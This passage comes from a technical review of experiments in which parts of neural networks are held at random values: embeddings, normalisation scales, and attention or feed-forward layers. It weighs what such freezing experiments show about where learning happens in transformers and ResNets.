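Zhong and Andreas conclude that a random transformer can already perform these tasks, "up to a choice of encoding scheme". This qualification is important because the choice of encoding can contain much of the solution.

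In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) study a single attention layer with fixed random weights. They place a soft prompt before the input x, which is a list of freely chosen vectors that need not correspond to any words. They prove that for almost any random weights, and for any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth ones, some soft prompt makes the network approximate that function.

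The proof constructs the prompt. Take n sample points x₁, x₂ and so on, with the function's values y₁, y₂ and so on. For each point, solve a set of linear equations to find a vector whose attention score depends on its distance from x and whose contribution to the output is the value yᵢ. The layer's output is then close to

sum of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)·yᵢ, divided by the sum of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²),

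where h sets how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance. This is a weighted average of the stored values, and the nearest samples count most. The frozen layer compares and averages, while the prompt supplies everything specific to the function, including its values. More accuracy takes a longer prompt. For a function of one variable with a bounded slope, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3), so making it ten times smaller requires a prompt about thirty times as long.

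The embeddings in a random transformer have much less freedom than this. Each token gets one vector, whatever else is in the input, and training can't add positions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain away the results on the four tasks. But it does mean that a random network can compute almost any function under some encoding, including a function whose every value comes from the encoding. Showing that such an encoding exists is thus little evidence of how much of the computation happens in the network and how much in the encoding.

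In modular addition, the random transformer was right on pairs it had never seen, so its embeddings can't merely store a list of answers. They also can't do the whole calculation, because each row of the embedding table depends on only one number. The frozen layers combine the two numbers. But the learned embeddings provide a large part of the solution by placing the numbers around a circle, which turns addition into a matter of angles.

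The needle task is easier to learn by training only the embeddings because Zhong and Andreas used a different token for a marker when it appeared as the final question. The "b" in the list and the "b" at the end therefore had separate embeddings, and training could give them whatever vectors made the random query and key matrices match them. In ordinary text, an induction head has to match a token to another copy of itself, and both copies use the same row of the embedding table.

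Selecting a subspace can also be most of what a network has to learn. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes experiments on a task with 120 possible answers, in which training was restricted to subspaces chosen in advance. With a suitable subspace of 17 dimensions, the network generalised after 150 steps in all ten runs. With a random subspace of 16 dimensions, it never even fitted the training data, and half of the correct subspace also failed. A small subspace helps only if it is the right one, so a network that finds it through its embeddings has learned something substantial.

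So "already present" is too strong a description of the whole algorithm. The random layers supply general operations, such as comparing positions and combining vectors, and the trained codes arrange the problem so that those operations solve it. The experiments establish the capability and dispensability claims for the four tasks, at this width and depth. They don't establish that the layers play no part in the learning when the whole model is trained as usual. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether the mechanism in a random transformer gradually develops into the fully trained one or full training reaches its mechanism in a different way.

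*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) followed a three-layer transformer through ordinary training as it learned to predict sequences from a random number generator, and compared each layer's weights at every step with their final values. The embedding reached a usable form first, and the deeper layers then changed more rapidly. This order is consistent with a network that first finds good codes for its early layers. But the deeper layers of a random transformer are frozen, so they can't change in this way, and the comparison doesn't show what those changes contribute.

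### More random layers make addition fail

Adding layers makes random transformers perform worse, though more layers might be expected to help if training selects from the functions that random layers provide. Adding frozen random blocks did lower the error in the ResNets that Zhang and colleagues studied. In random transformers, however, Zhong and Andreas found that two layers gave a lower loss on TinyStories than four. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, later tested decimal addition at greater depths, searching over training settings. The random transformer scored 100% with 2 layers, 23.5% with 8 and 22.9% with 16.

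They explain this by rank collapse, in which the vectors at different positions become increasingly similar as they pass through the layers. For example, suppose two positions hold the numbers 3 and 1, and each layer adds the average of the two to both. After two layers they hold 9 and 7, and after eight they hold 513 and 511. The difference is still 2, but it is now tiny compared with their average of 512, and normalisation shrinks it further. Random attention heads have a similar effect because they tend to spread their attention fairly evenly.

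As evidence, Dong and colleagues measured the covariance between the final vectors of different tokens, which is higher when the vectors are more alike. In random transformers, it rose from 0.002 with 2 layers to 0.021 with 8 and 0.054 with 32. They compared these transformers with a network they designed, which mixes positions in a fixed random pattern scaled to prevent collapse. Its covariance stayed below 0.003 at every depth, and it scored 100% on decimal addition at all three depths tested.

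The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The covariances come from language modelling on Wikipedia text, not addition, and they barely change between 8 and 16 layers. Covariance also rises when vectors merely become longer. The comparison network also had trainable feed-forward layers and value matrices, so careful scaling of the random mixing may not be the only reason it succeeds at depth.

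Dong and colleagues also propose that rank collapse explains subspace selection itself. The variance measurements are evidence against this. In modular addition, the ten leading directions accounted for 72.9% of the variance immediately after the embedding, before any random layer had acted, and only 44.7% after the second layer. In this task, the trained embeddings must have produced the concentration, and the random layers reduced it.

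The failure of the deeper networks shows that a failed freeze can be misleading. The trainable part was no smaller at 8 layers than at 2, and the two-layer result shows that addition doesn't require learning in the intermediate layers. A researcher who had tried only the deeper networks would probably have concluded that those layers must be trained. The deeper networks failed because of the particular random values in the added layers, whose scale full training could have corrected.

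### Freezing the embeddings and training the rest

The reverse experiment freezes the input embeddings and trains all the later layers. Each token then keeps an arbitrary vector, so anything the network learns about the token has to be in the weights of those layers.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, did this with 12-layer language models trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They varied the width from 128 to 2,048 and used two parameterisations, which are rules for adjusting starting values and learning rates as a network gets wider. In their version of the standard parameterisation, every layer's learning rate shrinks in proportion as the width grows, whereas in the maximal-update parameterisation the embedding's doesn't.

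Under the standard rules, freezing the embedding at its random starting values raised the loss only slightly, and at large widths the frozen and unfrozen models reached the same loss. Under the maximal-update rules, freezing it made training unstable and raised the loss considerably, though the gap narrowed as width increased. Part of the increase in loss at small widths comes from having fewer trainable weights. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and a width of 128, the embedding has about 6.4 million weights, while the 12 layers together have about 2.4 million. When Kalra and Barkeshli compared models with equal numbers of trainable weights, the frozen models did better than the unfrozen ones at small widths under the standard rules, but still did worse at every width under the maximal-update rules.

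They infer that later layers do not compensate for an untrained embedding, but their own results for the standard parameterisation at large widths suggest the opposite. The two sets of rules may differ because the effect of a freeze depends on the ordinary training it is compared with. In the two-weight network, a weight with a higher learning rate did more of the learning. Likewise, freezing the embedding of a wide network may do little harm if the embedding would have learned slowly anyway, and more if it would have learned fast.

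The embedding's learning rate has no effect once the embedding is frozen, so any remaining difference between the two frozen models must come from the other three settings that distinguish the parameterisations: the starting scale of the unembedding, the learning rate of the normalisation parameters and the scaling of attention scores. Each configuration had only one random seed, so small differences between the curves mean little.

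### Fixed codes for every token

Random embeddings give each token about 1,024 numbers of its own. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026) reduced this to 16 binary digits, just enough to distinguish the 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens in the vocabulary. Each token's input was its own number in binary, repeated 64 times to fill a vector of 1,024. This removed 67 million of the 537 million trainable weights. Bochkov's earlier *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) used frozen embeddings computed from pictures of the written characters, which contained some information about each token's form, whereas the binary codes identify the token and contain almost no other information.

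The 32-layer models trained on about 17 billion tokens, with three random seeds for each kind of input. Mean perplexity on held-out text was 2.36 with binary codes and 2.44 with a trained table. The two were about equally good, since the 3.3% difference is smaller than the spread between seeds, which was more than 4% for either kind. A version that scrambled the codes by a fixed reversible rule reached 2.39 with slightly less training, so the result doesn't depend on the exact numbering of the tokens.

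Compensation is unusually easy to see here. When a layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix, each of the 16 binary digits has one learned vector, the same for every token, and the layer adds up the vectors for the digits that are 1. The first trainable matrices thus learn a small shared embedding, and the non-linear parts of the network can then build separate features for separate tokens. The model still learns continuous representations of its tokens, as Bochkov stresses, but it learns them in the layers instead of the embedding table.

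The larger follow-up, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026), was less favourable to fixed codes. Bochkov trained models of about 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with one run per design. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the sensible continuation of a passage, PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word.

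| Input to the model | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained table | 57.8% | 72.7% | 47.7% |
| Binary codes | 52.4% | 70.5% | 42.8% |
| Binary codes, one extra layer | 52.9% | 70.5% | 42.9% |
| Binary codes, rescaled | 53.3% | 71.5% | 44.5% |

All the models learned a good deal of language, but the model with a trained embedding table did better than the others. The extra layer brought the number of trainable weights to within 2% of that model's and hardly helped, so the table's advantage isn't just a matter of size. The fixed-code models weren't catching up, either. On LAMBADA, the model with plain binary codes was 3.3 percentage points behind after 48 billion tokens and 5.0 after 100 billion.

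Rescaling the codes recovered some of the loss, so some of the apparent harm from freezing the embeddings came from freezing them at a poor scale. A typical unscaled code was about 35 times as long as a rescaled one, so the residual stream started with a very large vector. Binary codes also confine the input vectors to 16 dimensions, whereas the random embeddings of Kalra and Barkeshli used the full width. Bochkov lists the controls that would separate these effects, such as a trained table limited to 16 dimensions or fixed random codes of the same size, but did not run them.

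### When both directions work

Together, the two kinds of experiment resemble reciprocal freezing, in which one run freezes the layers and trains the embeddings, and the other does the reverse. If both runs succeed on the same task, the network could learn the behaviour in either part. But success in both runs doesn't show how ordinary training divides the learning between the parts, because the two-weight network also passed both tests, even though its weights shared the learning equally when trained together.

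The published experiments don't quite form such a pair, because the clearest successes with random layers are on small algorithmic tasks, while the experiments with frozen embeddings use ordinary text. They come closest to overlapping in language modelling, where trained layers can take over most of what an input table learns, but trained embeddings can't do the same for frozen layers. Freezing the layers nearly doubled the loss on TinyStories, while freezing the input table lowered benchmark scores by a few percentage points or, in some settings, had no measurable effect.

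The two trainable parts also overlap. In their main runs, Zhong and Andreas trained the unembedding along with the input embeddings, and Bochkov trained it along with the layers. With random layers, also freezing the unembedding ruined accuracy on modular addition but left it at 100% on the other three tasks. Bochkov ran no matching test with fixed input codes, so those models may need a trained unembedding. A true reversal of the random transformer would freeze both the input embeddings and the unembedding. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) comes closer to that design because its models used the same weights for the embeddings and the output layer, so freezing one froze the other.

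## Training only the normalisation parameters

Normalisation parameters occur in every layer of a transformer, unlike embeddings, which are only at the input and output. Training only the normalisation parameters of a randomly initialised transformer therefore gives the optimiser a little control throughout the network.

### Two trainable numbers per feature

The main experiments used image networks with batch normalisation. In these networks a feature, or channel, is the output of one small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. Batch normalisation handles each feature separately, over a batch of examples that the network processes together:

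1. Subtract the feature's mean over the batch, μ.
2. Divide by its standard deviation over the batch, σ.
3. Multiply by a trainable scale, γ.
4. Add a trainable shift, β.

Batch normalisation turns a value x into γ·(x − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x's channel across the batch, and γ and β are learned. In image networks, the result usually goes to a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Layer normalisation instead takes the mean and standard deviation over one token's vector.

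Suppose a feature has the values 3, 9, 11 and 17 on four pictures. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.

| γ | β | Values after the ReLU | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0.2, 1.4 | unchanged |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0.6, 4.2 | amplified |
| −1 | 0 | 1.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | inverted |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | switched off |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.4 | active on more pictures |
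| 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | active on fewer pictures |

The filter is the same in every row. The next layer adds up many such features using its own fixed random weights, so changing the γs changes the mixture. But each γ scales its feature equally for all outgoing connections, whereas ordinary training could adjust each connection separately.

### ResNets with random filters

Frankle and colleagues froze all the filters and the output layer of their ResNets at random values and trained only γ and β. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy with 8,300 trainable parameters, 0.48% of the total. Ordinary training reached 93.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

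Deeper and wider networks were more accurate. Accuracy was 48% with 14 layers and 82% with 866, while making the 14-layer network 32 times as wide raised it to 73%. Extra layers lowered accuracy on decimal addition in random transformers, but the number of trainable parameters stayed the same in that case, whereas here it grew with depth from about 1,100 to 64,700. In the networks here, depth also helped when the number of trainable parameters was similar, as a 434-layer network was seven percentage points more accurate than the widest 14-layer one.

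On ImageNet, training only γ and β placed the right label among the network's five best guesses 17% of the time with 50 layers and 32% with 200. Part of the difficulty was that a random output layer had to separate 1,000 classes. Training the output layer as well raised this accuracy to as much as 57%. In the 200-layer network, training the output layer alone gave only 2.7%, even though it has more than ten times as many parameters as the normalisation layers. Training only the unembedding of a random transformer had similarly fallen short.

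Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018), in *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, had earlier tried the same freeze on CIFAR-10, with much weaker results. A DenseNet, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, reached 60.85% accuracy, and a wide ResNet reached 30.2%. Both networks were trained for only ten passes through the data. The later experiments used 160 passes, and networks with similar numbers of trainable parameters reached about 80% and 70%. The architectures also differed, so training time may not account for the whole gap.

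### The same number of weights elsewhere

Perhaps γ and β are not special, and training any few thousand weights in a large network would be enough. The 866-layer network has 64,700 normalisation parameters, more than a third of the total number of weights in the 14-layer network.

As a parameter-matched control, Frankle and colleagues left γ and β at their starting values and instead trained two randomly chosen weights in each filter. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 points lower than when they trained γ and β, and on ImageNet it never exceeded 4%. Choosing the same number of weights at random across each layer, rather than two per filter, did no better. To match the accuracy of training γ and β on CIFAR-10, they had to train 8 weights per filter in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones, four to eight times as many parameters.

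The control rules out the number of trainable parameters as a sufficient explanation. Earlier experiments by Rosenfeld and Tsotsos could not do this, because they had no such control and their accuracies were low. γ and β probably have an advantage because each one affects more of the network than a single weight does. A filter in the last stage of the standard CIFAR-10 networks has 576 weights, and changing two of them barely alters what the filter detects, while γ and β can rescale, invert or silence the whole feature.

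A few thousand trainable weights can do more as a complete set of learned filters than as normalisation parameters adjusting a much larger set of random filters. Frankle and colleagues trained small ResNets in full, choosing their sizes so that each had about as many weights as a large network has γs and βs. The best of these did 5 to 10 points better than large random networks in which only the γs and βs were trained.

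### The partly frozen network works differently

The trained values of γ show that the partly frozen networks did not solve the task in the usual way. The table compares the 110-layer network for CIFAR-10 with a 101-layer network for ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, only γ and β | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, only γ and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ between −0.01 and 0.01 | 4% | 27% | 5% | 33% |
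| Mean of γ | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of γ | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Setting the near-zero γs to exactly zero did not reduce accuracy, so the networks had stopped using those features. In the CIFAR-10 network, a quarter of the γs were negative, compared with about 5% after ordinary training. Across the networks in the study, 28% to 39% of the ReLUs output zero more than 99% of the time when only γ and β were trainable. With ordinary training, the figure was at most 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

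Frankle and colleagues describe this as learning to disable random features. Weight decay may have disabled some of them. It was applied to γ as well, and under the CIFAR-10 settings it alone would shrink γ by a factor of about 27 if the task loss gave no gradient for it. Some features may therefore have faded because they were useless, even if removing them did nothing to reduce the task loss. However, the same decay was used in ordinary training, where the filters could learn, and few features ended up unused.

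When only γ and β are trainable, they have to sort through random filters, which are poor features, discarding some and inverting others. Most of that sorting is unnecessary when the filters can learn, so good accuracy with only γ and β trainable doesn't show that they play this role in ordinary training. The best starting values also differ between the two cases. Starting γ and β both at 1 raised accuracy by one to three points in the partly frozen CIFAR-10 networks, but with every weight trainable it lowered accuracy in some networks and made many runs of the deepest ones fail.

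Freezing only γ and β supports the same conclusion. It lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 on ImageNet, and did not lower it at all in VGG networks, an older design without residual connections. Burkholz (2024), in *Batch Normalization Is Sufficient for Universal Function Approximation in CNNs*, explains why γ and β are easy to replace. Multiplying a feature by γ has the same effect as multiplying all the weights of its filter by γ, and a bias can replace β. Trained filters can therefore, in principle, compensate fully for frozen γ and β, whereas trained γ and β compensated only partly for frozen filters.

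Rosenfeld and Tsotsos argued that if networks with mostly random weights can perform well, attempts to interpret the features of trained networks "may be less meaningful than thought". The differences in γ count against this inference. A network limited to random features uses them differently from how an ordinary network uses learned features, so its performance is weak evidence about what those learned features mean.

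### What scales and shifts can express

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved that multiplying and shifting random features can reproduce a trained network exactly, given enough features. The core of the proof is a set of linear equations.

Take the earlier task with two inputs and the targets 2x₁ and 3x₂, which a single trainable weight could not solve. Suppose a frozen first layer computes four features: h₁ and h₃ are both x₁ + x₂, and h₂ and h₄ are both x₁ − x₂. A frozen second layer combines them, after scaling, into two outputs:

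y₁ = γ₁h₁ + γ₂h₂ + γ₃h₃ + γ₄h₄

y₂ = γ₁h₁ + γ₂h₂ − γ₃h₃ − γ₄h₄

The target's four weights are 2 and 0 for the first output and 0 and 3 for the second, and each gives one equation in the γs. The solution is γ₁ = γ₄ = 1.25 and γ₂ = γ₃ = −0.25. With these values, the network outputs exactly 2x₁ and 3x₂, although no frozen weight has changed.

If the weights are random and there are as many features as target weights, such a system has a solution with probability one. This still holds with a ReLU between the layers if the inputs are bounded. A large enough β keeps every feature positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the next layer's β subtracts the offset this adds.

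This construction requires a frozen network much larger than the target network. A fully connected layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 weights, so reproducing it takes 4,096 random features and over half a million frozen weights to connect them. The construction doesn't reduce the number of trainable parameters, since each target weight needs its own γ. Giannou and colleagues also proved a version for networks that are deeper instead of wider, with skip connections that carry signals past layers. All these results concern which functions the network can represent, not whether gradient descent would find the right γs and βs.

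Burkholz extended the theory to convolutional networks and tested that gap. Burkholz trained an 18-layer network to 94.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then calculated values of γ and β that made a much larger random network imitate it. The random network scored 94.1%. Matching a single layer of 64 channels took 36,801 random channels. Because the calculation starts from a trained network, the γs encode its weights in another form. Like the soft prompts that Hsu and Lai constructed, they supply everything specific to the task.

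In a second experiment, Burkholz trained γ and β from scratch in a random network large enough to represent a target with an accuracy of at least 94%. The trained network reached only 90.35%, even with extra channels and a longer warm-up for the learning rate, so the optimiser failed to find suitable values that existed. The random ResNets that Frankle and colleagues trained were far narrower than these constructions require, so they may have fallen short because they had too few features as well as because of the optimiser.

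The theory also suggests why switching features off could help. All of a layer's random outputs feed into the next layer, whether or not they are useful there. Switching some of them off leaves fewer outputs to get right, so the γs before them can satisfy a larger share of the remaining equations.

Training the shifts without the scales can be enough. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that a wide enough network with random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region when training changes only the hidden units' biases, which act like β. In the proof, the random layer is so wide that it happens to contain units resembling those of a suitable trained network, and very negative biases silence all the others. The proof requires an enormous width, but much narrower networks worked in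 experiments. A network with 32,000 hidden units and one set of random weights learned seven image-recognition tasks, each with its own trained biases. On most of them, its accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size, which had nearly 800 times as many trainable parameters. Since the frozen weights were identical for all seven tasks, the differences between tasks had to be in the biases.

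### Normalisation in transformers

Frankle and colleagues suggested a further test on transformers, which have different normalisation layers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its numbers and multiplies each number by γ. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean and has no β. Training only its weights can therefore rescale each block's inputs but can't add a shift to them.

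Researchers working on transformers have mostly trained the normalisation weights of pretrained models. ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, adapted the language model BERT-large to a set of language-understanding tasks. They trained about 51,000 weights, 0.015% of the total, and compared this with training the same number of randomly chosen weights. The scores below are for held-out development data.

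| Task | All weights | Layer normalisation | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 76.5% | 74.0% | 60.7% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 87.7% | 83.6% | 83.9% |

Tuning layer normalisation did much better than tuning the random weights on RTE, barely better on sentiment, and slightly worse on QQP. In random ResNets, the equivalent control did much worse throughout. A pretrained model already has useful features, so small changes in many places may be enough to redirect them. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) uses a framework that assumes a pretrained image transformer already extracts all the information the new task needs. Tuning normalisation alone would probably fail otherwise.

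Similar results have appeared in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), training only the normalisation weights, 0.0035% of the model, gave an overall accuracy of 41.8%, against 44.9% for training every weight. IA³, another method that trains only scaling vectors, reached 22.3%, so a small set of multipliers doesn't work equally well everywhere in the network. The scores include what the model could already do before this training, so they overstate what the normalisation weights learned.

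Reinforcement learning may hardly use the normalisation parameters when it is free to change every weight. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared models before and after such training and found that the normalisation layers had almost never changed. The two results come from different models and training runs, but together they fit the pattern in the ResNets, where weights that can do much of the learning when trained alone may do little of it in ordinary training. The comparison used bfloat16, a number format that rounds away changes smaller than a few tenths of a per cent of a weight's value. Normalisation scales are often much larger than the entries of the weight matrices, so an update of the same size is more likely to be rounded away.

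## Holding attention or the feed-forward layers at random values

Dong and colleagues froze one kind of component in every layer of a transformer and trained the rest. This leaves far more of the network free to compensate for the frozen parts than training only the embeddings or the normalisation parameters, which keeps almost the whole network frozen. Their experiments are relevant to the common view that attention fetches information from the context and the feed-forward layers store facts.

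### Three partly frozen transformers

Write h for the vectors entering a layer, one column for each token position. An ordinary attention head computes its shares as

A(h) = softmax((W_Q h)ᵀ(W_K h)/√d),

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices and d is the head's dimension. The feed-forward layer turns each vector x into W₂φ(W₁x), where φ is a simple non-linear function. Dong and colleagues compared the standard transformer with three variants:

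- Frozen query-key attention uses the same formula for A(h), but W_Q and W_K stay at their random starting values. The embeddings, the value and output matrices and the feed-forward layers all train.
- With frozen feed-forward layers, W₁ and W₂ stay at their random starting values, while the attention matrices and the embeddings train.
- Static random attention, which Dong and colleagues call MixiT, replaces A(h) with a fixed matrix, I + W − W̄. Here I is the identity matrix, W is random, and W̄ holds the average of each column of W. The value matrices and the feed-forward layers train.

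The first variant still responds to the input, because h appears in the formula for A(h), and training can redirect its attention by changing h. In static random attention, h does not appear in the formula, so each position combines the others in the same proportions whatever the tokens are. Subtracting W̄ makes these proportions add up to one, as softmax shares do, though some are negative. At a width of 512 and a length of 256 tokens, the entries of W have a standard deviation of only about 0.003, so each position keeps its own vector almost unchanged and adds a small mixture of all the others. This is the scaled design that avoided rank collapse in the comparison with deeper random transformers.

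Freezing the feed-forward layer fixes two-thirds of the weights in a standard block, while freezing the query and key matrices fixes one-sixth.

Two earlier models had used fixed mixing. Synthesizer replaced attention shares with random or learned matrices, FNet replaced them with a Fourier transform, and both stayed competitive on some benchmarks. Dong and colleagues wanted to know which tasks this works for.

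### Looking up a token

The variants differed most on retrieval, where the network has to find a token earlier in the input, then output the token that followed it. All four networks had two layers, four heads and a width of 1,024, and Dong and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each.

| Network | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | 100% |
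| Frozen query-key attention | 97.01% |
| Static random attention | 11.24% |

Retrieval evidently requires no learning in the feed-forward layers and hardly any in the query and key matrices. The network with frozen query and key matrices fell three points short, but this is weak evidence that those matrices need to learn anything. A random transformer of the same width and depth also has frozen query and key matrices, and it reached 100% on the similar needle task. The network with frozen query-key attention can represent every solution available to the random transformer, and more, so its remaining errors probably come from how training went.

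Static attention did very badly at retrieval. Dong and colleagues explain that a static attention layer is a linear function of its input, so it can't express a lookup. This limit applies to the attention layer but not to the whole network, which also has trainable feed-forward layers. With a finite vocabulary and a fixed length, random mixing almost always gives different inputs different vectors at the last position. A wide enough feed-forward layer could then map each vector to the right answer, but it would need to store an astronomically long list of vectors and answers, which makes retrieval impractical rather than strictly impossible.

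Dong and colleagues also used a harder task, k-hop induction, which chains up to 16 lookups within a sequence of 100 tokens, with each lookup giving the token to look up next. They tested on only 100 sequences, so the results can reveal large differences between the variants but not small ones.

On other tasks, static attention is enough. It classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with about 93% accuracy, presumably because a review's words reveal its tone without any lookup. Dong and colleagues therefore propose static attention as a litmus test for whether a task needs in-context reasoning. A success shows that the network can do the task without input-dependent attention. A failure is less informative because it may depend on the number of heads. With 16 heads per layer, static attention scored 34.7% on decimal addition, but with the best settings, which included 64 heads, it scored 100%.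 The 16-head result alone would have wrongly suggested that addition needs input-dependent attention. Each head mixes the positions in its own random way, so extra heads give the feed-forward layers more mixtures to use.

### How an induction head forms under the freeze

Dong and colleagues found an induction head in a network with frozen query-key attention. A first-layer head and a second-layer head worked together as in the "b 2 c 3 b" example, although training never changed either head's query and key matrices.

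In the first head, every position must attend to the one before it. Trained embeddings can produce this pattern by giving each position a vector that scores highly against the preceding position's vector under the frozen matrices. The second head must match two copies of the same token. The first head's trainable value and output matrices can help with this, because they determine what information the first head passes to the second.

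Suppose the second head's frozen matrices turn the current token "b" into the vector (1, 3) and "c" into (2, 1). The score of an earlier position is the dot product of this vector with the vector the first head wrote there. If the first head writes (1, 0) for "b" and (0, 1) for "c", the second head attends to the wrong positions. Training can correct this by changing the first head so that it writes (−1, 2) for "b" and (3, −1) for "c".

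| Current token | Score for "b" before | Score for "c" before | Score for "b" after | Score for "c" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

After training, "b" gives more than 99% of its attention to the position marked "b". The first head has learned to produce output that undoes the scrambling by the second head's random matrices. This change in output compensates by doing exactly what a change to the second head's query and key matrices would otherwise have done. It also works when both copies of the token share one embedding, because only one copy passes through the first head.

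Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* that a single fixed pair of query and key matrices can produce any sparse attention pattern to a chosen precision if the input vectors are free to change. In their construction, the query matrix reads one part of each vector and the key matrix another, so any two positions can get a high score without affecting the rest much. The required dimension grows only logarithmically with sequence length. But they designed these matrices for the purpose and chose the input vectors afresh for each pattern. A transformer trained with its query and key matrices frozen at random values has to produce suitable vectors from whatever tokens arrive.

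Induction heads in ordinary networks also depend heavily on earlier parts. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces where one such head, in the sixth layer of a trained transformer, gets its inputs. About 88% of the key came through two earlier heads that attend to the previous token. Zeroing both heads lowered the induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01, although its own weights had not changed. This dependence makes it less surprising that training earlier heads can create an induction head.

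### Where ordinary training puts the induction head

The frozen network shows that induction can be learned without training the query and key matrices, but when those matrices are trained, much of the learning may still happen there. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised training, the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer can change in only 19 independent ways. By the end of training, only three of these had grown large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label that now carries a matching item, and one outputs that label. The first two are in the merged query-key matrices. Training only these three made the induction head appear slightly sooner.

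In this network, most of the induction head is learned in the weights that Dong and colleagues froze. But the simplified design guarantees this, because its input vectors are random and fixed and it has no value matrices. Training therefore can't recode anything before it reaches the second head.

Muşat and colleagues also trained a standard attention-only transformer with trainable embeddings and value matrices. They found the expected pattern, in which each position scores its predecessor highly, in the product of the embeddings with the query and key matrices. The product combines all these matrices, so we can't tell from it which of them learned the pattern. Resetting only the query and key matrices would show whether the trained head relies on changes to them, but it might rely on those changes only because the embeddings had adapted to them.

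### What the frozen matrices can express

Dong and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about a single layer that has many attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Its query and key matrices are frozen at random values, while its value matrices and feed-forward weights are trainable. They prove that such a layer can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. A function is causal if its output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones.

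The proof treats each head as a random feature. A head's random matrices determine how it averages the input vectors, and the trained weights combine these averages, much as a readout combines the units of a random vector functional link network. According to the proof, some combination will be close to the target if there are enough heads. The theorem gives no upper bound on the number needed.

The written proof also relies too much on the heads. At the first position there is only one token to attend to, so every head gives it a weight of 1 and returns a linear function of that token, whatever the head's random matrices are. Adding more heads can't produce a nonlinear function such as the square of an input. The feed-forward layer could, but the proof treats that layer as optional. The proof also starts from an earlier theorem about transformers with many layers, without explaining why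 the result should hold for a single layer.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, obtained a narrower result that does count heads. They considered one layer with M heads, frozen random query-key matrices and trainable values, with a ReLU in place of the softmax. Its targets are averages, over all the other tokens, of a smooth function of the current token and one other. The expected squared error is at most a constant times

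(d² + log M)·B/(δM),

where d is the dimension of the input vectors, B measures the complexity of the target, and δ is the allowed probability of an unlucky draw of the random matrices. If d is 64, the factor (d² + log M)/M is about 64 for 64 heads, and falls to 0.01 only at around 400,000. A bound of this kind can be very pessimistic, but it provides no support for expecting good results from the 4 to 64 heads that Dong and colleagues considered.

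The distribution of the frozen values matters too. Fu and colleagues proved that when the query-key matrices are drawn around the identity matrix instead of around zero, the layer needs fewer examples to learn certain functions of how similar the current token is to the others. Matching a token to an earlier copy of itself depends on this kind of similarity, so a model that fails to learn it with matrices centred on zero might succeed with matrices centred on the identity.

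Neither theorem explains the induction head that formed. Muşat and colleagues argue that the standard mechanism needs two layers, because a label and the later copy of its item share no information until a first layer moves some between positions. A single layer with an unlimited number of heads would have to solve the task another way.

Training may not find good weights even when they exist. It can find them in the setting that Fu and colleagues studied, because the output is linear in the trainable values and any convex loss therefore has no bad local minima. This guarantee no longer holds if the embeddings, the feed-forward weights or a second layer are also trained. It can also be hard to determine whether good weights exist. *On the Expressive Flexibility of Self-Attention Matrices*, a later version of the work by Likhosherstov and colleagues, proves that deciding whether attention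 of a fixed dimension above one can approximate a given pattern is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

### How close is close?

Dong and colleagues describe frozen query-key attention as competitive on language modelling, and say that even static attention comes surprisingly close to the standard transformer. They report the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the gaps look smaller than they are. Their results on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, were as follows.

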